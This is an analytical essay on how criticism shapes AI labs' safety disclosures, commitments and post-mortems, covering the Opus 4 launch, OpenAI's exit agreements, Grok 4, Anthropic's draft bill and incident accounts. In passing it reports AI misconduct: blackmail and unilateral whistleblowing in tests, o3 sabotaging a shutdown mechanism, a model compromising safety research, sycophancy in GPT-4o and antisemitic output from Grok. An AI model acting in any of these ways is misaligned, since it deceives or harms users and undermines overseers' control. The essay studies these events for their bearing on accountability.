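Strict critics can keep D down by how they criticise. When an essay on Anthropic's safety plans appeared on the forum, aysja thanked its author and praised it for being clear enough to disagree with, then disagreed at length. aysja also described a less helpful response to criticism. Several times, someone had replied that Anthropic's conduct would look better to a person who knew what was happening behind the scenes. This kind of private reassurance requires almost nothing of the company, and outsiders can't check it.

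### The backlash to Claude Opus 4

The launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a test of whether backlash makes labs disclose less. Anthropic released the model with a full safety report, which even included a warning from its outside testers, Apollo Research, against deploying an early version (Fortune, 2025).

Whistleblowing caused a second uproar, after the one over the blackmail result. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if Opus 4 thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or lock the user out. Among the reactions VentureBeat collected, the co-founder of one AI start-up said he would never give the model access to his computer, and another developer wrote that Anthropic's statements made him root a bit more for OpenAI.

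Many of these critics seem to have thought that Anthropic built the behaviour on purpose. VentureBeat also called it a "feature" at first, but later corrected the article. In the system card, Anthropic had described "concerning extremes" in narrow contexts and warned customers about the kind of instructions that triggered them. Bowman deleted his post, saying people had pulled it out of context. He explained that the behaviour appeared in tests where the model had unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

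The backlash therefore suppressed one disclosure, a researcher's informal post, while the system card stayed up. Other researchers may have become more careful on X afterwards, but nobody can count the posts they decided not to write.

Goldman predicted that other labs would disclose less, whereas Anthropic hoped they would disclose more. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, had told her that the company was putting pressure on all the labs to improve by sharing its safety standards.

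Anthropic's cards grew longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) gives 6 pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024, 120 for Opus 4, 150 for Opus 4.5, and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also kept covering the subjects that drew the backlash. Four months later, it published a card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sections on blackmail and whistleblowing. The Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026) covered sabotage and models' ability to notice that they are being tested.

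Some of the later results were unflattering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 assesses high-stakes misalignment risks. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes its conclusion that the overall risk was very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 remarked more often than other recent models on being in a test. A company that had decided to avoid alarming headlines would have had good reason to leave this out.

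A longer system card is not necessarily more candid. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which is when a model has seen the answers to a test during training. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that weakens the model on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The card did include a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. But the researchers thought Anthropic had reported such setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

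The missing contamination details are a loss, but the 2025 uproar was not about contamination, so it probably does not explain why they disappeared. The quiet reporting of bad results fits the theory better. In the model, a lab either discloses a failure or doesn't, but a real lab can publish a bad result on a page where few journalists will notice it. It then incurs less than the full D. If someone criticizes the lab later, it can reply that it disclosed the result at the time, which lowers H too.

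Anthropic's rivals were already disclosing inconsistently before the backlash. OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1 and Google's late one for Gemini 2.5 Pro both predate it, so the backlash can't have caused either lapse. OpenAI did publish a card for its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) puts its length at 31.5 pages, with about 16 on the most serious risks. Shortly before Opus 4 came out, OpenAI also launched a web page to report its safety tests over time.

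The evidence on what happened afterwards is mixed. Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Stanford HAI, a research institute, recorded falling transparency scores at several companies in 2025. But Simula's researchers found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reported safety setbacks comparable to Anthropic's. They still rated Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google on contamination and on comparisons with competitors' models.

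This evidence gives Goldman's prediction only weak support. Google's reporting was thin before the backlash against Anthropic, and commercial rivalry could explain why it stayed thin. A month before the backlash, former Google DeepMind researchers had told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Stronger evidence would be a draft system card containing an alarming result that a lab cut after seeing the reaction to Opus 4.

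Anthropic may also be an unusual case. It presents itself as the careful lab, so it has more to gain from openness than most companies do, and more to lose if someone catches it hiding a failure. A company with a different reputation might not have kept publishing as Anthropic did.

System cards may be the wrong place to look for signs that the backlash made labs more secretive. Days after the launch of Opus 4, an outside group called Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Goldman noted that this undercut OpenAI's new show of transparency. Anyone with access to a released model can run such tests, so outsiders are fairly likely to find the problem and a lab gains little by hiding it. They are much less likely to learn of an error in training code or an incident during an internal test, because the evidence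 is on the company's own servers. If the backlash did make labs more secretive, it was probably about failures of this kind.

### Promises under public pressure

Critics also press labs to say what they will do in future. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of human-level AI at Google DeepMind, thinks labs should mostly refuse to make firm commitments in response. He explained why in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, speaking for himself and not for Google.

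Shah uses "commitment" to mean a written statement that the company will do something now and in the future, without changing its mind. But the best course of action changes. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding more writing about AI alignment to models' training data, so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since reversed, and researchers now worry that a model may learn from such writing to imitate a malicious AI, or learn how its overseers plan to catch it. A lab that had promised to add the data would be stuck with a harmful policy.

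Shah's bigger objection is that commitments don't work, because a company that makes one in a blog post can get out of it later. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. The first version used the word "commit" a lot, and later versions weakened the language. Google's equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework, avoided the word from the start. Critics called it weak, but Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. He says Google is so paranoid about its public statements that he trusts them more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though he works for Google and so isn't neutral.

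Critics attacked Google despite its caution. aysja found it alarming that Google's framework contained no commitments, but was at least as critical of Anthropic's policy, under which the company could respond to a worrying test result by asking whether the test had been too strict. However, only Anthropic had made promises that critics could later accuse it of breaking. A lab that wants to avoid trouble might conclude that it should say less about its plans.

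Wiblin raised several objections. A company may want to protect itself against future temptation, and rivals can coordinate more easily if each knows what the others will do. Outsiders have to campaign for something specific, even if it later proves to be a mistake, because they can't campaign for a company to do whatever turns out to be right. And people who don't trust a lab's staff will not be very reassured to hear that the staff want to stay flexible.

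Wiblin then suggested promises that seem unlikely to go out of date, such as giving access to any auditor who meets reasonable requirements. Shah liked these better, but he could imagine them backfiring too. A promise to share information might oblige Google to send details of its weapons-related tests to an evaluator with poor security. He would rather have expert auditors or a detailed scorecard judge what companies are actually doing. Wiblin compared this to how central banks keep in constant contact with the banks they supervise, and Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted.

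Shah also expects companies to find ways around any fixed rule. Separately, he criticises the demand that labs test a model before they release it. Because launch schedules are tight, the demand gives companies a strong incentive to make their tests quick, when they could probably run better ones with more time. A company can then keep its promise to test while learning less about the model.

In February 2026, after the interview, Anthropic released the third version of its policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In a note added to the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin said that the new version mostly dropped the term "commitment" too, and that Anthropic's justification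 was related to Shah's.

Shah was right that the company could drop its promise when it wanted to. But the change does little to support his argument that promises go out of date. Researchers had changed their minds about training data, but nobody had discovered that dangerous models are safe without safeguards. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, it gave in to the kind of temptation that Wiblin thought commitments should guard against. The change could equally be a reason to make such pledges legally binding.

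The case is also weak evidence about promises that labs make under pressure from critics. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, when no law required one, and chose the strong wording itself. A company might drop a reluctant promise even sooner, or it might keep the promise because the people who demanded it are still watching.

When Anthropic dropped the pledge, most mainstream coverage described the company as walking back its core safety promise, and some people who follow it closely decided that no lab's commitments can be trusted. A lab that had never made the pledge would have avoided this reaction, and Anthropic's competitors will have noticed. If they respond by promising less, the public will have less to hold them to. Shah would reply that the public will at least know more accurately what the labs are going to do.

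## How criticism gets failures fixed

Critics can't change a lab's training code or contracts themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can, or someone that person has to listen to, such as an engineer who could easily leave for another lab, a large customer, a shareholder or a senator. These people care about different things, so a complaint that alarms engineers may not matter to customers.

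### Staff who might leave

Wiblin argues that labs fear that staff will leave if they conclude they work for the bad guys, and that hiring will get harder. The fear is reasonable because few people can do frontier research, rivals would gladly hire them, and many joined a lab partly because they believed it took the dangers seriously. An executive may find it easier to ignore a hostile headline than a team leader who has read it and wants an explanation. Wiblin therefore addresses some of his criticism of Anthropic to its own staff and asks them to speak up.

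The fear of losing staff pushes a lab towards whatever most of its staff want, which may not be more caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he soon returned. The directors reportedly believed that Altman had misled them, and several of the employees most worried about safety apparently did not sign.

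People who leave also stop arguing inside the company. By May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their concerns about safety had left, including two the company had reportedly fired. Each departure embarrassed the company but left fewer people to object the next time. A threat to resign may do more good than a resignation if managers believe it.

It also matters which employees are unhappy. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that she and the 1,385 others who had signed the open letter on pacing AI made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. That implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. A lab could probably replace a tenth of its staff within a year or so, but this would be much harder if the tenth included its chief scientist, and the chief scientists of both OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

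Staff can only object to what they know about. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted its draft AI bill privately, making it hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose it.

### Customers and investors

Customers care about failures that could hurt them. A business that lets an AI agent edit its code will want to know if the agent sometimes deletes data, and it can switch to another lab's model. But customers won't notice if the lab made a mistake when grading the model's reasoning. Customers can also punish a lab for being open, as some developers did when Anthropic described Claude's whistleblowing.

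A lab may keep an important customer even after a shocking failure. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic material on X. Days later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had probably chosen xAI before the scandal, since government purchases take months to arrange, but they still went ahead with the contract.

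Investors became more important to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Shareholders who bought after that warning can't easily complain whether or not the company slows down for safety.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that the shares rose about 9% that day. Actualno also cites CNBC but gives 5%, perhaps because the price moved during the day. Investors evidently did not panic over a short delay. But this was one day in a volatile stock's first weeks of trading, and Anthropic had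 released new models that month, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long delay.

Investors have a reason to demand a fix when a failure could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. If the harm falls on outsiders who can't sue, shareholders may lose nothing. Pressure from investors therefore depends partly on how strong the law is.

### Rivals' researchers and legislators

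Criticism from a rival's researcher is most persuasive when the rival already takes the precaution that the criticised lab skipped, because that lab can't claim that nobody could have done better. Readers may still suspect a commercial motive. Researchers are less likely to criticise a failing that their own lab shares, so criticism from rivals can bring the worst lab up to the industry's usual standard but will seldom raise that standard.

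Legislators can force a lab to act, and the prospect of a law may change its behaviour before a vote. But AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump in resisting new rules, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Labs also try to shape the laws that do pass. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of that money went to lobbying for regulation, so the total doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid it.

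### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In early 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later counted OpenAI's shrinking safety staff, said he gave up equity so he could still criticise the company.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. Piper then reported that company documents containing such clauses carried his signature. By 23 May, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticise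 it.

Critics seldom win this much in a week. It helped that OpenAI could fix the problem by having lawyers send letters, without doing new research or delaying a launch. The clause also threatened employees OpenAI needed to keep, since anyone with shares could imagine being in Kokotajlo's position. Labs have made more disruptive changes, such as the training pauses of 2026, but those followed break-ins by their agents as well as criticism.

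OpenAI was vaguer about its power to exclude people from share sales. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges, so the company can punish critics by leaving them out. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in these sales. But when US senators asked OpenAI to remove any contract terms that would let it exclude people, it answered only that it had never cancelled vested equity. The senators had no quick way to make it address the exclusion terms.

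### Grok 4 without a system card, 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, collected the reactions of researchers at rival labs. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that there was no information about any tests for dangerous capabilities, and said the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods.

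Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's release reckless. He admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems with their safety reporting, but said they at least did some testing before release and wrote down what they found. This concession made him more persuasive, because he was holding xAI to a standard that imperfect companies already met. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, but without published results, nobody outside the company could check his claim.

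xAI published a card for Grok 4 dated 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism, and another for Grok 4 Fast in September. So the company did start doing what Barak and Marks wanted. But people had already used Grok 4 for six weeks without the information, and a card that arrives after the launch can't help outsiders argue against launching.

Criticism from rivals may have hurried xAI, but the company had other reasons to act. In February it had published a draft of its risk management policy and promised a new version within three months. It missed that deadline and released the new version on 20 August, the same day as the model card, so the card may have been part of the overdue work. EU rules for general-purpose AI models had also begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, under which companies document their safety testing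 for regulators. The code doesn't require a public card, but a company that has to write the document can publish a version of it with little extra work.

### Anthropic's draft AI bill, 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out its terms. The government could block a model only if it foresaw imminent harm that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could intervene. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

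Wiblin added that a stop order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would then have to prove its whole case again. He was unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Yeni Şafak, in *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, pointed out that Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate without a strong federal law.

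Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less harsh. In comments that Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing it. He thought it was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, but better on auditors' access to information. He also understood why someone who took safety seriously might limit the government's emergency powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

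Anthropic had reason to fear the White House. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepted the concern but thought it was a reason to leave more power with the states. Failing that, he suggested letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that a dangerous model could still be challenged if the commerce secretary declined to act. Anthropic's fear of the White House can explain why its bill made the Commerce Department go to court, but not why the bill took powers away from California.

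Anthropic first defended the draft bill as sensible policy. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October, four days after the leak, the company had said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi thought Cimino was offering to fix details without admitting what was wrong with the bill as a whole. Wiblin noted that states would still lack the power to halt training or deployment themselves. He also reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed this to communication.

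Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, now calling for federal law to set a minimum and for states to be free to adopt stricter rules. He also proposed letting the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies could still be sued for harm even if they followed the new rules.

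That would address several of the October complaints, but the essay isn't binding. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei describing the essay as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It also quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Anthropic has started to apply some of the ideas to itself in a milder form. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a powerful new model to help build its successor, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days.

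By the time of the essay, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A company that wanted to influence the next bill had good reason to move toward the same position, regardless of what its critics had said in October.

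Anthropic's promise to revise the draft came before both the election and Trahan's proposal. Anthropic might have edited a discussion draft anyway, but it probably wouldn't have announced this four days after the leak if nobody had complained. Critics can therefore take most of the credit for the small concession in October, but only part of the credit for the larger one in November.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, 2026

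OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote, in posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a manager had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that, according to the researchers' open letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

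OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a note of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

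Outsiders can't tell who is right. In OpenAI's favour, Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But Wiblin found it suspicious that OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. The timing would also fit a single leak investigation, and Wiblin cites later reporting in The Wall Street Journal that the firings grew out of one. Even if there was a leak, the company might have punished people it found less troublesome more lightly.

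On 8 October the researchers published their letter, which asked OpenAI to let outside assessors work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and protect open discussion. OpenAI replied within a day that it supported all three requests and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Before the firings, it had already promised to bring in assessors, so this was not a new concession. Korbak had feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, and the attention may at least have made that harder.

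OpenAI did not reinstate the researchers or say what the breach of trust was. Backing down would have harmed the company far more than backing down over the exit agreements did. It would have had to admit that its investigation was wrong or that its managers had acted in bad faith, and it might have faced a lawsuit.

The dismissals may also have weakened the staff pressure that Wiblin relies on. Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups now know they could be next. If her former colleagues believe this, they will be more cautious, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. OpenAI could reassure them by letting a trusted outsider examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the private details.

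### Whether the labs would have changed anyway

In each of these cases, a change or promise followed the criticism, but this doesn't prove that the criticism caused it. The lab may have already planned the change, as Altman said of the exit paperwork. Another event around the same time, such as an election, may have prompted it. Luck also plays a part, because critics tend to attack a lab after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better with or without criticism.

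To measure the effect of criticism, we would need to know what the lab would have done without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but a similar lab that escaped criticism can give a rough idea. Take two imaginary labs that both publish their system cards late. Critics attack lab A, whose delay then falls from 40 days to 10. Over the same period, the delay at lab B, which nobody criticised, falls from 35 days to 15. Lab A improved by 30 days, but lab B improved by 20 without any criticism, so the estimated effect is

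(40 − 10) − (35 − 15) = 10 days

Looking only at lab A would make the effect seem three times as large. But the estimate from comparing the two labs could also be too low. If lab B's staff read the attacks on lab A and hurried to avoid the same treatment, criticism also caused some of lab B's improvement. There are only a handful of frontier labs and they watch each other closely, so it may be impossible to find one that the criticism did not affect.

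Internal records would help show whether criticism prompted a fix. If OpenAI could show emails from before Vox got in touch about correcting its exit agreements, Altman's claim would be more believable. If a draft of Anthropic's bill from early October already let states pass stricter laws, critics would deserve less credit for that provision. Courts and legislators can sometimes obtain such records, but ordinary critics rarely can.

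### Evidence from workplaces and hospitals

*Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, uses a much cleaner comparison. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violations. Its offices generally did so when the penalties at a workplace reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A factory facing penalties of $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one facing $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release. Johnson compared cases on either side of the cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violations.

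Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry after a press release named one. Within five kilometres of the named workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations than they otherwise would have. Workers also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He also found suggestive evidence that employers worried about how their own workers would react, which is close to Wiblin's explanation for AI labs.

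Johnson's result is good evidence that public criticism of one company can make others behave better, but critics of AI labs often lack the agency's advantages. The agency sent its own inspectors, so employers could not avoid publicity just by keeping quiet. Its press releases described specific violations of known rules, so a neighbouring employer could work out what to fix. When critics instead attack something a lab chose to reveal, its competitors can protect themselves by fixing the same fault or by revealing less. The result therefore applies best to failures that outsiders find for themselves, such as a missing system card.

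Public scrutiny can also improve a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. This let patients choose better surgeons and gave surgeons a reason to improve, but surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 12% risk. Her expected death rate is 4%. If she refuses the 20 sicker patients, it falls to 2%, although she operates no better than before. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment misses.

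In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. They used national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards. They measured how ill patients had been before treatment by hospital spending on them in the previous year. By this measure, bypass surgery patients in the two states became about 4–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Patients and hospitals were better matched, which was a benefit. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The economists concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

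AI labs have similar ways to look better. If critics count the alarming results in each system card, a lab can choose easier tests. If they count missing cards for frontier models, a lab can decide that a model isn't a frontier model. OpenAI gave that reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card.

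## What labs' post-mortems contain and who checks them

A lab can disclose a failure but explain it badly. A short apology may win as much goodwill as a full investigation, even though other labs learn almost nothing from the apology. Critics therefore need a way to judge the explanation as well as the failure.

### The parts of a useful post-mortem

Software companies have long written post-mortems of their outages, and good post-mortems have much the same parts. A timeline records when the fault entered the system, when somebody noticed it, when staff stopped it and when they told the people affected. Readers can work out the disclosure lag from these times. The company should also explain how it learned of the fault, because if customers complained before any alarm went off, the monitoring failed too.

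The direct cause might be a wrong setting that an engineer typed. The contributing conditions are whatever let that setting reach customers. Perhaps no test covered it, or the only person who would have spotted it was on leave. A company that corrects only the setting is just as exposed to the next typing error.

Each corrective step needs an owner and a date, because a task with no specific owner tends to be put off until after the next launch. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, includes a model post-mortem for an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine. Its list of repairs names an owner for each and shows which are finished. In a public account, naming a team instead of a person would be enough. Some months later, somebody should check that the steps worked, ideally by recreating the original fault to see whether the new test detects it.

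### Blameless post-mortems and just culture

The Google book also recommends that post-mortems be blameless. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers misunderstand how people really do the work and another failure becomes more likely.

Hospitals and airlines use a related idea called just culture, which doesn't protect everyone from punishment. In the version David Marx wrote for hospitals in 2001, managers console a person who made an honest slip, coach one who drifted into a risky shortcut, and punish one who knowingly ignored a serious danger. At an AI lab, the slip might be a typo in a configuration file, and the shortcut might be skipping an overnight test that the whole team skips. An engineer who switched off monitoring of agents that had already attacked another company would be reckless.

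A blameless post-mortem moves responsibility for a failure from the engineer to the organisation, which set the deadline and decided not to pay for the test. If the public then excuses the organisation too, nobody is held responsible. Punishing a lab may still cut off information, just as punishing an engineer may, because the lab knows things that the public doesn't and the engineer knows things that the manager doesn't.

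The public also gets less in return for leniency than a manager does. A manager who gives up the right to punish can read the logs, ask more questions and order a repair, while a public that forgives a lab may get only a short blog post. The lab may have profited from the risk by launching earlier, whereas an engineer who skips a test usually gains only a little free time.

Just culture is still useful to critics, because they can ask which of Marx's categories a lab's conduct fits. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to spread the idea, recommended asking whether a similarly trained person would have done the same thing in the same situation. That question is too lenient for labs, since every lab might skip the same check, just as most tug owners once went without radios. It is better to ask what the lab knew about the danger. Critics can also help keep post-mortems blameless inside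 labs by criticizing the company and not demanding the engineer's name.

### Three accounts from 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each published an account of a failure in a product that millions of people used. The table compares the fullest account from each lab with the list of parts.

| | OpenAI, May | xAI, July | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | By day | By hour | By day, for each bug |
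| How the lab noticed | Early use and feedback | Barely explained | Users' complaints |
| Direct cause | Tentative | Specific | Specific |
| Contributing conditions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrective steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners and dates for them | No | No | No |
| Later check | Not promised | Not promised | A few days' monitoring |

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A few days later, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and offered general remedies such as "building more guardrails". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

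OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can favour agreeable answers. Combined with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, so the company launched it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. Willison was delighted with the post and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage. OpenAI may have been writing it before he complained, because it said it had been investigating since it withdrew the update.

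OpenAI's most valuable disclosure was that it had overruled its testers, because outsiders could not have discovered this. It did not say who made the decision, whether a deadline influenced it, or whether the model had harmed anyone. Of the six changes it announced, the most useful was a promise to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trials looked good. Critics can hold OpenAI to that promise more easily than to its promise of an extra testing phase "in some cases".

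When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers to prompts designed to draw them out had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. GPT-4o's sycophancy was milder than in April, but it had persisted for months after OpenAI withdrew the bad update.

xAI explained three failures of its chatbot Grok within six months, and each time it pointed to a change in the software or instructions around the model. In February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, the company blamed a former OpenAI employee, as The Decoder recalls. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It promised to publish these prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review and to have a team watch Grok around the clock, according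 to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI blamed a rogue employee, which is roughly the opposite of a blameless post-mortem. It did not explain how one person got around the review process and changed what Grok told the public, which a useful account would have done.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI deserves credit for publishing these lines, because other developers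 could learn from them. But Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. An instruction to match the tone of a post explains those references less well than it explains Grok's replies to extremists.

xAI also did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. Since it had promised stricter reviews in May, readers needed to know if the new process had missed the problem or if the update had never gone through it. Instead, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company called the failure an isolated incident. After the explanations of February and May, this was hard to believe.

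From 5 August 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude made some of its answers worse, for instance by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates of each bug and, for the first, how many people it affected. That bug initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that time had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

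Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. The company admitted that its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules had also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that went wrong. By 9 September it had told customers about the bugs in a status notice, which Willison reproduced. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company monitored its fixes for a few more days before declaring the incident resolved.

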